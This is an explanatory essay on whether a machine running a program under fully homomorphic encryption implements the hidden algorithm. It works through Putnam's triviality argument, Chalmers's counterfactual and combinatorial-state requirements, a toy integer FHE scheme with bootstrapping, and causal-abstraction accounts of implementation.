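# Encrypted and obfuscated computation as a test of what it is to implement an algorithm

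## What is the puzzle about a computation run in encrypted form?

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without ever holding the data in readable form. Whoever has the secret key can decrypt the result and get the same answer that an unencrypted run would have given. The cryptographer Craig Gentry found the first such scheme in 2009. Its obvious use is privacy. A hospital, for example, could process its records on a rented server without revealing them to the server's owner.

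FHE also bears on the philosophical question of what must be true of a physical machine for it to run one algorithm and not another. A machine that computes under FHE gives correct answers for whatever input its owner supplies, which is good evidence that it runs the algorithm. But at every step its working data looks random to anyone without the key, so an inspector without it could examine every bit of memory and not identify any value the algorithm is supposed to be handling.

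### Implementation

Philosophers say that a physical system *implements* an abstract computation when it runs that computation. This relation needs explaining because computations are abstract and machines are not. Addition takes two numbers to a third, but an adding machine has no numbers inside it. Someone presses a sequence of buttons, and the presses cause a pattern to appear on a display. In the chapter *Interpretational Semantics*, the philosopher Robert Cummins explained how such a device can still add. The button presses and displays can be interpreted as numbers in such a way that whenever the presses stand for *n* and *m*, the display they cause stands for *n* + *m*.

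Whether the machine adds doesn't depend on the labels on its buttons. Suppose, as Cummins does, that the buttons carry the wrong numerals and the wires of the display are crossed. The machine still adds, and its owner just has to work out again what stands for what. Or suppose that archaeologists dig up a device that old documents describe as an adding machine. They can turn the handle and watch it move, but until they find the right interpretation, they see only motion. On Cummins's account, it was an adding machine all along, because the right interpretation existed whether or not anyone knew it.

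A machine adds if it gives the right outputs for its inputs. To run a particular *algorithm*, it must also go through certain states along the way, because two algorithms can compute the same function by different steps. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of bubble sort and merge sort, which both put a list in order.

Hilary Putnam proposed the most permissive account of implementation in the 1960s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* presents it under its later name, the simple mapping account. On this account, a system implements a computation as long as there is a function from the system's physical states to the computation's states (a *readout map*) under which the physical changes match the computational steps. If the computation goes from state *s*₁ to state *s*₂, then whenever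 the system is in a physical state that the map sends to *s*₁, it must go next into one that the map sends to *s*₂. The map need not be short or natural, and nobody has to know it.

Even ordinary hardware leaves some freedom in how to map its physical states to computational ones. Campero and colleagues reproduce a standard example, a circuit element that outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. The element computes AND if 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts stands for 0, but it computes OR if the labels are swapped.

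### The triviality argument

Putnam later showed how far that freedom goes. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out his argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Outside radiation keeps disturbing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. Let the readout map send every state the rock is in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes to A, and its states during the other minutes to B. Under this map the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any automaton without inputs and for nearly any object.

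If that is right, we learn almost nothing about a laptop from being told that it is running a spreadsheet, since the desk is running it too. The theory that thinking is a kind of computation has the same problem, because it would apply to rocks as well as to brains. A few philosophers accept this result. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, keeps the simple mapping account and concludes that implementation is something an observer ascribes to an object, not an intrinsic property of it. Most others keep the idea of a map but restrict which maps count.

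Chalmers, for instance, objects that Putnam fitted the map to one actual run. A real implementation must also get the transitions right for other cases, such as the rock starting in a different state or a cloud passing over, and Putnam's map doesn't cover these. Chalmers also shows that, for automata without inputs, any object containing a reliable clock and a dial can meet this demand, so he adds the requirement that separate parts of the system correspond to separate parts of the computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys other restrictions, including a requirement of causal links between the states and a preference for maps that a short program can specify. The matter is still open. Kersten (2026), reviewing one recent proposal in *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini's The Physical Signature of Computation*, finds the line between a laptop and a bucket of water "more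 difficult to justify than one might initially expect".

Philosophers devised these restrictions mostly to exclude objects such as rocks and pails of water, whose apparent computation comes entirely from a contrived map. Encrypted computation is a harder case because the machine does all the processing and only the map looks contrived.

### Computing on ciphertexts

An FHE scheme consists of four operations. Vitalik Buterin's *Exploring Fully Homomorphic Encryption* has an everyday example that illustrates them, in which someone wants an outside company's spam filter to check a set of emails without letting the company read them.

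1. *Make keys.* The owner of the emails generates a secret key, which stays at home, and public keys for encrypting and for computing. The one for computing is the evaluation key.
2. *Encrypt.* The owner turns the emails, the plaintext, into ciphertexts and sends them off.
3. *Evaluate.* The company applies its filter to the ciphertexts with the help of the evaluation key, and gets out another ciphertext.
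4. *Decrypt.* The owner applies the secret key to that ciphertext and reads the verdict, spam or not spam.

The company knows which filter it ran, but it doesn't learn what the emails said or how the filter classified them. A program is also a string of symbols, so an owner who wants to hide the program too can encrypt it along with the data and have the other party run a general-purpose interpreter on both.

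Program obfuscation, a related technique, rewrites a program to hide how it works while letting anyone run it and read its outputs unencrypted. The form that matters most here is indistinguishability obfuscation, in which no efficient procedure can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that are the same size and give the same output for every input.

### A brain emulation with its key in another galaxy

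A couple of years after Gentry's discovery, Andy Drucker, then a student of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, used FHE in a philosophical thought experiment. Aaronson brought it to a wider public in an August 2014 talk, *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* In the thought experiment, someone homomorphically encrypts a program that simulates your brain, runs it on Earth, and hides the only copy of the decryption key in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer appears to be turning meaningless strings into other meaningless strings. Aaronson asks whether it is "silently producing your consciousness".

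Aaronson returned to the same case in a 2022 blog post, *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, and stated it more exactly in the comments. Nobody in this galaxy can distinguish the program's state at any moment from uniformly random bits in polynomial time, meaning a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Computer scientists usually treat this as the standard of feasible computation. The claim is therefore about what anyone here can find out with realistic resources. It leaves open whether the information is in the machine for someone with unlimited resources to find.

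In the 2014 talk, Aaronson compares the case with some older ones. In one, every person on Earth plays the part of a single neuron and passes slips of paper to the others. In another, an enormous lookup table stores in advance your brain's response to every possible sequence of stimuli. Each of these allows an easy answer that Drucker's case does not. Someone who doubts that the table thinks can say that it only stores the answers, but the encrypted emulation takes every step of the original program, using considerably more computation. The people with their slips of paper also take every step, but a patient observer could follow what they were doing. The archaeologists with their adding machine could likewise hope to stumble on the interpretation. An observer of the encrypted run, however patient, has no feasible way to interpret it without a key that is millions of light years away.

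Jason Resch independently came up with a version in January 2017 in which the owner keeps the key. He imagines a function that takes the complete state of a brain at one moment to its state at the next. Any logic circuit reduces to additions and multiplications, and FHE can perform both on ciphertexts, so a second party can repeatedly apply the function to an encrypted brain state without learning anything about that state. Suppose the second party runs a year's worth of steps and sends back the result. The owner decrypts it and has a file describing the brain as it would be after that year, presumably including its memories of the year.

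Resch finds both answers awkward. If the encrypted run was conscious, how did that mind have access to its own states without the key? If it was not, the emulation was a philosophical zombie, which functions exactly as a conscious being would but has no experience, at least until somebody decrypted it. The worry about access is probably less serious, because the later states of the emulated brain depend on its earlier states in the same pattern as in an unencrypted run, and no step requires anyone, inside or outside, to decrypt anything. Resch's further questions are harder to dismiss. Would it make a difference if the owner decrypted the state after every step? What if someone deleted the key before the run began? The machine running the emulation performs the same operations whatever happens to the key, so if the key matters, facts about a machine's computation depend on something outside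 the machine.

### Three questions

Discussions of these cases run together three questions, which could well have different answers:

- Does the machine implement the algorithm that has been encrypted?
- Is there a mind in the machine?
- Should an agent count the encrypted run as a run of itself?

The main question here is what counts as implementing an algorithm, and it arises even for programs that nobody thinks have experiences, such as spam filters. When a company evaluates a spam filter on ciphertexts, we can ask whether it is implementing the filter. This case already includes everything puzzling about the readout map.

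Deciding whether the machine implements the brain program would not settle whether it is conscious. John Searle holds that brains are conscious because of their biological causal powers, so he could grant that the machine implements the program and still deny that it is conscious. Aaronson explores, without quite endorsing, the idea that a conscious system must continually amplify microscopic fluctuations into lasting records, in a way that no clean digital description of the system captures. An ordinary digital computer does have such a description, so on this view the emulation would presumably not be conscious even if it ran unencrypted. Campero and colleagues describe another reason the two questions could have different answers. Whether a system computes something depends on what it would have done with other inputs, while many people think that whether it is conscious depends only on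 what it actually does.

The question about agents is clearest in a case that Aaronson credits to the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key used to encrypt them, but she lacks the decryption key, and breaking the encryption would take exponential time. So she uploads her brain to a computer, destroying the original, encrypts the emulation under the same public key, and has the machine compute what happens when the encrypted Alice reads the encrypted emails. Ordinary encryption would not allow this, because the encrypted Alice and the encrypted emails could not interact. If the run counts as Alice, then Alice has read the emails. She cannot get their contents out of the encrypted computation, because that would amount to breaking the encryption.

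In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that Alice should expect to experience nothing if she goes through with it, unless perhaps Alice knows the decryption key or could break the scheme by brute force. Kosoy, who works on a formal theory of agents called infra-Bayesian physicalism, reasons that Alice experiences reading the emails if and only if the universe runs the program "Alice" with the emails as input, and in Kosoy's sense of "runs" it does not. Someone who defines running a program differently can accept the same link between running and experience and conclude that Alice should expect to read her emails.

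Much of the writing about encrypted runs approaches implementation through consciousness. Drucker's and Resch's questions are both about consciousness. *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, by Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2025), is the most developed recent argument; it is also about consciousness, and starts from a machine with its key nearby. Drawing a conclusion about implementation from one about consciousness requires an extra premise. If every implementation of the right algorithm has a mind, then someone who is sure that the encrypted machine has none must deny that it implements the algorithm. Inferring that the machine implements the algorithm because it has a mind requires a stronger premise, that nothing else about the machine could account for the mind. Someone who rejects both premises can have firm views about what the encrypted emulation feels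 without being any closer to deciding what it computes.

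## What happens inside a machine that computes on encrypted data?

To decide what an encrypted machine computes, we first need to know what it does at each step. The easiest scheme to follow by hand comes from *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers* (2010), by van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues. It only adds and multiplies whole numbers, while Gentry's original scheme relied on fairly advanced algebra.

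### Encrypting a bit

The secret key is an odd number *p*. To encrypt a bit *m*, which is either 0 or 1, the owner of the data picks two random whole numbers, a large one *q* and a small one *r*, and computes

*c* = *pq* + 2*r* + *m*.

The ciphertext *c* is a multiple of the key *p* plus a small remainder, 2*r* + *m*, where *m* is the encrypted bit. Since 2*r* is even, the remainder is odd if the bit is 1 and even if it is 0. To decrypt, the owner subtracts the multiple of *p* nearest to *c* and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. This works as long as the remainder is less than half of *p*, since a larger one would put *c* nearer to a different multiple.

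Suppose the key is 101. The owner encrypts a 1 using *q* = 7 and *r* = 2, and gets 707 + 4 + 1 = 712. Encrypting another 1 with *q* = 3 and *r* = 1 gives 303 + 2 + 1 = 306. The two ciphertexts have nothing obvious in common, but anyone with the key can divide them by 101 and find that the remainders, 5 and 3, are both odd.

Someone without the key can now compute with these numbers. Adding them gives 1018, which is 8 more than a multiple of 101. Since 8 is even, the sum decrypts to 0, the XOR of the two original bits (XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1). Multiplying them gives 217,872, which is 15 more than a multiple of 101. Since 15 is odd, the product decrypts to 1, the AND of the two bits.

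The same thing happens with any pair of ciphertexts, provided the remainders stay small. Adding two ciphertexts adds their remainders, and the sum is odd exactly when one remainder is odd and the other even, which is the rule for XOR. Multiplying them multiplies the remainders, and the product is odd only when both remainders are odd, which is the rule for AND. XOR and AND gates, together with the constant 1, are enough to build any logic circuit. A machine can therefore run a circuit on encrypted bits by adding ciphertexts wherever the circuit has an XOR gate and multiplying them wherever it has an AND gate.

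### A two-bit machine

Suppose a machine's whole memory is two bits, *a* and *b*. At each step it replaces (*a*, *b*) with (*b*, *a* XOR *b*). If it starts at (1, 1), it goes to (1, 0), then (0, 1), then back to (1, 1), so it repeats every three steps.

The encrypted version starts at (712, 306). At each step it replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, a + b).

| Step | New ciphertext | Nearest multiple of 101 | Remainder | Decrypts to | Should be |
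|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 712 | 707 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| start | 306 | 303 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1018 | 1010 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1324 | 1313 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2342 | 2323 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3666 | 3636 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6008 | 5959 | 49 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 9674 | 9696 | −22 | 0 | 1 |

For five steps every ciphertext decrypts to the right bit. After three steps the plaintext state is (1, 1) again, but the ciphertext state is (1324, 2342), and it will never return to (712, 306) because the sums keep growing. Someone who watched the machine without the key would find no three-step cycle. They would probably say, correctly, that it was generating a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two.

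### Noise and bootstrapping

The machine fails at the sixth step. The plaintext state should have returned to (1, 1) a second time, but the new ciphertext, 9674, decrypts to 0. The remainders have been adding up along with the ciphertexts, from 5 and 3 to 8, 11, 19, 30, 49 and then 79. Because 79 is more than half of 101, the multiple of 101 nearest to 9674 is now 9696, and subtracting it leaves −22, which is even.

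Cryptographers call the remainder the *noise* of a ciphertext. The owner has to include the random part, because without it every encryption of 0 would be an exact multiple of *p*, and anyone who had a few of them could find *p* as their greatest common divisor. Multiplication makes the noise grow much faster than addition does. The product of 712 and 306 has a noise of 15, and multiplying it by 712 again would raise that to 75.

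A longer key raises the limit but does not remove it. Van Dijk and colleagues calculate that the number of ciphertexts a machine can safely multiply together is roughly the length of the key divided by the length of the noise. With a 10,000-bit key and 100 bits of noise, that is about a hundred. A scheme with such a limit is only "somewhat" homomorphic.

The owner could reset the noise by decrypting a ciphertext and encrypting the bit afresh, but then the owner would have to be on hand throughout the run. Gentry's solution, *bootstrapping*, uses the fact that decryption is itself a computation, which takes a ciphertext and a key and returns a bit. The machine can therefore carry it out on an encrypted key:

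1. Before the run, the owner encrypts the secret key bit by bit and includes the result in the evaluation key.
2. When a ciphertext gets close to the noise limit, the machine feeds it into the decryption circuit along with the encrypted bits of the key.
3. The machine runs this circuit homomorphically, as it would any other. The output is a new ciphertext, which encrypts whatever the decryption circuit would have returned, and that is the original bit.

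The noise in the new ciphertext comes only from running the decryption circuit, so it starts at the same level however noisy the old ciphertext was, as long as the old one could still be decrypted. If that level leaves room for at least one more gate before the next refresh, the machine can carry out a computation of any length. No readable bit appears at any point, because the key supplied to the circuit and the result are both encrypted.

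Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* explains the idea with a story about a jeweller, Alice, who has her workers assemble rings inside locked gloveboxes so that they can't steal the gold. The gloves stiffen after a minute's use, but the boxes are flexible enough to fit inside one another. Alice therefore supplies a second box with the key to the first locked inside. When the first pair of gloves stiffens, the worker pushes the first box into the second through a slot, unlocks it using the second pair of gloves, and carries on with the ring.

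Bootstrapping works only if a scheme can run its own decryption circuit without exceeding the noise limit. The integer scheme can't do this as it stands, because dividing by *p* takes too many layers of gates. Van Dijk and colleagues moved some of the work out of decryption by adding a long list of fractions to the public key. A secret few of these fractions add up to almost exactly 1/*p* (ignoring multiples of 2), and the new secret key records which ones. Anyone can multiply a ciphertext by every fraction on the list in advance, so decryption only has to add up the results for the secret few and round the total. The scheme's security then depends on a further assumption, that the list doesn't help an attacker.

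Handing out an encrypted copy of the secret key also carries a risk, since the usual definition of security doesn't cover messages that depend on the key. One option is to assume that the scheme is *circular secure*, meaning that it remains secure even when the key is published encrypted under itself. Using a chain of keys instead, each encrypted under the next, avoids this assumption, but the length of the chain limits how many layers of gates the machine can run.

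In the circular version, the machine keeps an encrypted copy of its own secret key in memory for the whole run. If Drucker's brain emulation runs this way, the key hidden in another galaxy is the only readable copy.

### The wiring stays visible

FHE by itself hides the data but not the program. Whoever runs the circuit has to know where to add and where to multiply, and so knows what the gates are and how they connect. If the two-bit machine used a key large enough to be secure, an inspector who knew the scheme could still see that the machine was adding, infer that the hidden operation was XOR, and write down the rule (*a*, *b*) → (*b*, *a* XOR *b*). They could also deduce that the hidden state was either going round a cycle of three states or stuck at (0, 0), which the rule leaves unchanged. But they couldn't tell which or, if it was cycling, which state it was in.

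An owner can also hide the program by encrypting it along with the data. The machine then runs a *universal circuit* on both, which takes a description of another circuit and an input, and returns the output that circuit would give. Gentry suggests this for searching files stored with a cloud company, so that the company learns neither what is in the files nor what the owner is looking for. The universal circuit's wiring is still visible, but it is the same for every program up to a certain size.

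The encrypted brains of the previous section differ in what an inspector could learn from them. Resch's version encrypts only the brain state, so an inspector could in principle study the circuit and discover that it simulates a brain. If the connections between the neurons are built into the circuit and not supplied as data, the inspector might even discover whose brain it is. Drucker's version also encrypts the program, so the same inspector would find only a general-purpose interpreter.

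### No branching on hidden data

Ordinary programs constantly look at their data to decide what to do next. A bank's program might send a warning if a balance is negative and otherwise do nothing. A machine working on ciphertexts can't do this, because nothing in it shows whether the encrypted condition holds. Instead, it works out both branches and combines the results so that only the right one survives. If *s* is the condition (1 for true, 0 for false) and *x* and *y* are the results of the two branches, the machine computes

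*sx* + (1 − *s*)*y*.

This equals *x* when *s* is 1 and *y* when *s* is 0, and the machine performs the same operations in both cases.

Loops need similar treatment. A program that would normally stop as soon as it found an answer has to run for a number of rounds fixed in advance, and any leftover rounds don't change the result. Gentry points out that shortcuts through memory are lost too. An ordinary binary search finds an entry in a sorted list of a million by looking at about twenty entries. The encrypted search has to involve all million, because skipping an entry would reveal that it was irrelevant. The length of the output also has to be fixed in advance. Someone who asks for every file containing a keyword must also say how much data to send back, and the machine pads or cuts the answer to fit.

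*SoK* (Guan et al., 2026), a survey of more than 125 works on running programs under FHE, concludes that programs behave "in an intrinsically different way" there than on plaintext. If the original program takes one branch and skips the other, the encrypted run carries out both. The encrypted run therefore matches, step by step, a rewritten program that computes the same function through a fixed sequence of operations, rather than the original run with every state scrambled. The original and rewritten programs are different algorithms, like bubble sort and merge sort.

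The machine matches the original program more closely when it runs an encrypted interpreter. The interpreter carries out one instruction of the program per cycle, and at the end of each cycle memory holds the program's current state in encrypted form. Within a cycle, though, the machine computes the result of every instruction the program might have called for and keeps only one of those results.

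### Decryption is a small job

A trivial scheme could satisfy the definition of FHE, and both of Gentry's papers rule it out. The company attaches a description of its spam filter to the encrypted emails and sends everything back. The owner then decrypts the emails and runs the filter on them. The answer is correct and the company learns nothing about the emails, but the owner has done all the filtering.

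To rule this out, cryptographers require FHE to be *compact*. The output ciphertext must be no larger than a fixed size and no harder to decrypt than a fresh one, however large the circuit. Decrypting each bit of output therefore takes the owner as much work after a billion steps as after one.

Bootstrapping also requires the machine to run the decryption circuit within the noise limit, so the circuit must be *shallow*, with few layers of gates between input and output. Decryption is therefore a short calculation for anyone who has the key, and it leaves the main computation to the machine. This matters when we consider decryption as a candidate for the readout map.

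### What keeps the data hidden

The version with the key 101 is not secure, because anyone could try every odd number up to a few hundred. Gentry's example settings for the real scheme depend on a *security parameter*, λ, which sets the level of protection. The noise has λ bits, the key has λ² bits, and the random multiplier *q* has λ⁵ bits. If λ is 100, a single encrypted bit takes about ten billion bits, or more than a gigabyte.

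The standard definition of security uses a game in which an attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and guesses which it is. The scheme is *semantically secure* if no polynomial-time attacker can do noticeably better than chance, meaning that any such attacker's advantage must shrink faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of λ as λ grows. Each message needs many possible ciphertexts, just as 712 and 306 both encrypt a 1, because otherwise the attacker could encrypt both messages with the public key and see which result matched.

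This definition needs no separate clause about computing on the ciphertexts, because evaluation uses no secrets. Anyone with the initial ciphertexts and the public keys could perform the whole run themselves, so an inspector who watches the machine for a billion steps learns nothing they couldn't have worked out from its starting state.

For the integer scheme before bootstrapping, van Dijk and colleagues prove that anyone who could win the game could also solve the *approximate greatest common divisor problem*, which is to find *p* given a list of numbers that are each close to a multiple of *p*. Nobody has proved that this problem is hard. The reason to think it is hard is that the known attacks fail when the numbers are large enough.

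The scheme's public key is a list of this kind, so it contains enough information to determine the secret key. Van Dijk and colleagues describe the crudest way to find it. An attacker takes two numbers from the list, guesses their remainders, subtracts the guesses, and computes the greatest common divisor of the results. With 712 and 306, the correct guesses are 5 and 3. Subtracting them leaves 707 and 303, and the greatest common divisor is 101. Trying every pair of guesses is certain to find *p*, and with the recommended settings probably no other candidate will fit. But if the noise is 100 bits long, there are about 2²⁰⁰ pairs to try.

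Much the same is true of public-key encryption in general. Someone with unlimited time could run the key-generating procedure on every possible random input until it produced a given public key. The secret key generated with it would decrypt correctly, because a scheme counts as correct only if every matching pair of keys works. So the public or evaluation key normally determines what the ciphertexts mean, even though nobody can feasibly work that out from the key.

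Without a public key, the meaning of the ciphertexts may not be settled. The two-bit machine runs without one, and 712 and 306 alone are compatible with more than one secret key. If the secret key were 89, 712 would decrypt to 0, since it is an exact multiple of 89, and 306, which is 39 more than a multiple, would decrypt to 1.

Most FHE schemes in use today rely on a different problem, called *learning with errors* (LWE). It involves a long list of linear equations in several hundred unknowns, using arithmetic that wraps around at some fixed number, as hours do on a clock. If the equations were exact, a computer could solve them by the elimination method taught in school. In LWE, each equation is off by a small random error, and elimination adds these errors together until they swamp the answer. Cryptographers assume that nobody can feasibly recover the unknowns, or even tell the right-hand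 sides of the equations from random numbers.

To encrypt a bit with LWE, the owner, who knows the secret values of the unknowns, writes a new equation with a small error in it. If the bit is 1, the owner also adds half of the wrap-around number to the right-hand side. To decrypt, the owner puts the secret values into the equation and checks whether the difference between the two sides is close to zero or to half the wrap-around number. Cryptographers class LWE as a lattice problem because solving it amounts to finding the point of a high-dimensional grid, or lattice, nearest to a given point. For efficiency, practical schemes mostly use Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, structured variants whose equations follow an algebraic pattern.

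Even with these variants, an encrypted run on an ordinary processor is typically at least thousands of times slower than the same computation on unencrypted data. In November 2026 Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum algorithm that solves some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that the two problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, attacking even the smallest current standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured LWE. Designers who no longer trust the structured variants can build FHE on unstructured LWE, though it will run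 even more slowly.

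## Does the decryption function make the machine an implementation of the hidden algorithm?

On the simple mapping account, a machine implements an algorithm if some readout map makes the machine's physical changes match the algorithm's steps. An encrypted run has an obvious candidate for this map: decryption with the secret key, which takes a ciphertext state of the machine to a plaintext state of the algorithm. To qualify, decryption must fit together with the steps. Decrypting the machine's state and then taking a step of the algorithm has to give the same result as letting the machine take its own step on the ciphertexts and then decrypting. If *D* is decryption, *F* is the machine's step and *f* is the algorithm's step, the condition for a ciphertext state *c* is

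*D*(*F*(*c*)) = *f*(*D*(*c*)).

Egri-Nagy (2016), in *Finite Computational Structures and Implementations*, uses an equation of this form to define implementation in general. Cryptographers use the same kind of equation to define "homomorphic", so every working FHE scheme satisfies it.

We can check this with the two-bit machine, whose rule replaces (*a*, *b*) with (*b*, *a* XOR *b*). The encrypted version starts at (712, 306) with the key 101. Decrypting this state gives (1, 1), and one step of the algorithm turns that into (1, 0). If we instead run the encrypted machine for one step before decrypting, it moves to (306, 1018), which also decrypts to (1, 0).

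The equation holds for any two ciphertexts whose remainders add up to less than half the key, not just for these particular numbers. The toy machine goes over that limit at its sixth step, but a machine that bootstraps never does. We can also leave ciphertexts with too much noise out of the map. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012) allows this for states that a machine can't reach from its starting states.

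### Fixing the map before the run

Putnam's map for the rock satisfies a similar equation, but only because he built it afterwards to fit the states the rock had gone through. The owner of an encrypted machine chooses the key before choosing any input, and the same key decrypts every run. The owner can decrypt the answer without already knowing it, and usually runs the machine to find it out.

To pass Chalmers's counterfactual test, the two-bit machine must produce the right successor even from states that never came up. After two steps it holds (1018, 1324), which stands for (0, 1). If we replace 1018 with 712, an encryption of 1, the hidden state becomes (1, 1) and the machine then moves to (1324, 2036). Since 2036 is 16 more than a multiple of 101, this decrypts to (1, 0), the right successor of (1, 1). The original run never included the state (712, 1324), and nobody chose the key with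 that state in mind.

Someone without the key could also make a change like this. In the integer scheme, the plain number 1 is a valid encryption of 1, and adding 1 to any ciphertext flips the bit inside it, provided there is room for the extra noise. An inspector can therefore change the hidden state in a known way and be sure the machine will respond as the algorithm requires, without seeing the old state or the new one.

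Some philosophers reject the counterfactual test. Bishop argues against Chalmers on this point in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, while Mallah answers objections to the test in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*. The encrypted machine passes the test, so dropping the test would not disqualify it, whoever is right.

### Separate parts for separate bits

Chalmers adds a requirement to exclude objects such as the one with a clock and a dial. It uses what he calls a *combinatorial-state automaton*, whose state is a list of components, like the squares of a Turing machine's tape. The readout map must assign each component to an independent element of the physical system. Chalmers calls it a "natural requirement" that these elements be distinct physical regions, but he allows alternatives.

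A scheme that encrypts one bit at a time meets this requirement. Each bit has its own ciphertext in its own part of memory, and the map reads each part separately, using the same key. The ciphertexts also depend on one another in the same way the bits do. In the two-bit machine, the new first ciphertext depends only on the old second one, and the new second ciphertext depends on both old ones.

An automaton with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and a system that implements it must have the right successor for every one. Chalmers calculates that the chance of an arbitrary set of physical states meeting this requirement is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. An encrypted memory of 1,000 bits must have the right successor for each of its 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, and it does, because the homomorphic property covers all of them.

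Many practical schemes save time by packing several values into one ciphertext. The values then have no separate places in memory, so the machine fails the spatial version of the independence requirement. It would probably meet the looser version Mallah proposes, which judges the independence of components by information instead of location, because someone can change one packed value without disturbing the others.

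### Which algorithm is it?

Decryption sends many ciphertexts to the same bit, so the encrypted two-bit machine can run without ever repeating a state while the plaintext one cycles. Egri-Nagy's definition permits this because a set of physical states may stand for one abstract state, as long as the sets for different abstract states don't overlap. Ordinary chips also work this way, since a range of voltages counts as 1.

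The voltages that count as 1 are close together, but the ciphertexts of 1 are scattered among the ciphertexts of 0. One might object that such a set isn't a natural physical state. Chalmers considers the same objection to Putnam's rock argument and decides not to rely on it, because he can't find an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it.

The lost branches are harder to interpret. Suppose a bank's program writes a warning when a balance is negative. An encrypted run computes both branches, so decrypting every intermediate value will reveal a complete warning even when the balance is not negative, which the original program would never have written. Interpreted gate by gate, the machine therefore implements a fixed circuit that computes the same function as the branching program, but not the branching program itself.

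If the machine runs an encrypted interpreter, we can choose to decrypt its memory only at the end of each cycle, and we then see the original program's states in the original order. The counterfactual test works at this level too, since putting in an encryption of a different program state at the start of a cycle gives the right successor at the end. We already look only at certain moments with an ordinary processor, which may take several clock ticks to carry out one instruction, and we don't assign the program a state between those ticks. Chalmers regards such choices as fairly harmless, and his example is whether a Turing machine that writes a symbol and moves its head has made one transition or two.

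They can't all be harmless, though, because if we decrypted only the final answer, we couldn't distinguish bubble sort from merge sort. Curtis Brown argues that Chalmers's theory has a related problem, since a combinatorial-state automaton can perform any computation in a single step and so doesn't represent algorithms clearly. A claim about which algorithm a machine runs has to specify how finely we divide its steps. The encrypted interpreter implements the branching program at the level of instructions and a fixed circuit at the level of gates. These claims are compatible because, as Chalmers points out, one system can implement many computations.

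### Implementation under translation

Researchers who study neural networks have a more general version of the counterfactual test. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) turn it into a theory of implementation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They treat both the machine and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value from the values of others. An *intervention* overrides a rule, for instance by holding one variable at 1 regardless of the others' values. Roughly, the machine implements the algorithm if interventions on the machine correspond to interventions on the algorithm, and corresponding interventions always lead to corresponding results.

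Setting up the correspondence can take two stages. A *translation* recodes the machine's variables as new ones, one-to-one, so no information is lost. A *constructive abstraction* then groups the new variables and maps the values in each group to the value of one variable of the algorithm.

The paper's main example is a puzzle with two pairs of objects. The task is to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. Geiger and others had earlier looked for this algorithm in a neural network trained on the puzzle. They could not find it in any grouping of individual neurons, because the network had spread each intermediate result over many neurons. They found it after rotating the space of the neurons' activations, which is a fairly mild translation.

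A circuit running on bitwise ciphertexts doesn't need the translation. The digits of each ciphertext form a group, and decryption maps each group to one bit. Overwriting one valid ciphertext with another corresponds to setting that bit, and the rest of the circuit then computes with the new value. By this standard, the encrypted machine implements its circuit more directly than the trained network implements the puzzle algorithm. A translation is needed only when a ciphertext contains several packed values.

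### Any network, any algorithm

The definition leaves open which translations to allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if all translations are allowed, almost any neural network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The theorem also assumes that the network's layers lose no information about the input, that every output is reachable from every layer, that the inputs can be listed, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit in the right order.

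The team also trained such maps. They scored a map by taking an intermediate value from a run on one input, inserting it into a run on another, and checking whether the network's output changed as the algorithm's would. In one test, the model read sentences in which one friend gives something to another, and had to name the recipient. The maps reached a perfect score even on language models with random weights, which had never learned any English.

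Decryption maps handle new cases differently from the maps that revive Putnam's problem here, in a version that already includes counterfactuals. If a complicated enough map can find a grammatical algorithm in random numbers, successful decryption might prove very little. But when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its score collapsed. They describe the map in their theorem as an extreme case of overfitting, since constructing it takes perfect information about the network. A decryption map isn't fitted to the machine's behavior. The owner picks a key without having seen any run, and the key works on ciphertexts that nobody has produced before.

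The usual way to avoid the trivial result is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A linear readout multiplies each physical quantity by a fixed weight, adds the results, and checks whether the total is above some threshold. This can't decrypt ciphertexts. In the toy scheme, 712, 713 and 714 stand for 1, 0 and 1, so no threshold on the size of the number separates the ones from the zeros. With a secure public-key scheme, weighting the binary digits separately wouldn't help either. Anyone with the public key can encrypt as many known bits as they like, and there are fast methods for finding a linear rule that separates two sets of examples if one exists. If a linear readout could decrypt the ciphertexts, anyone could therefore find it and break the encryption.

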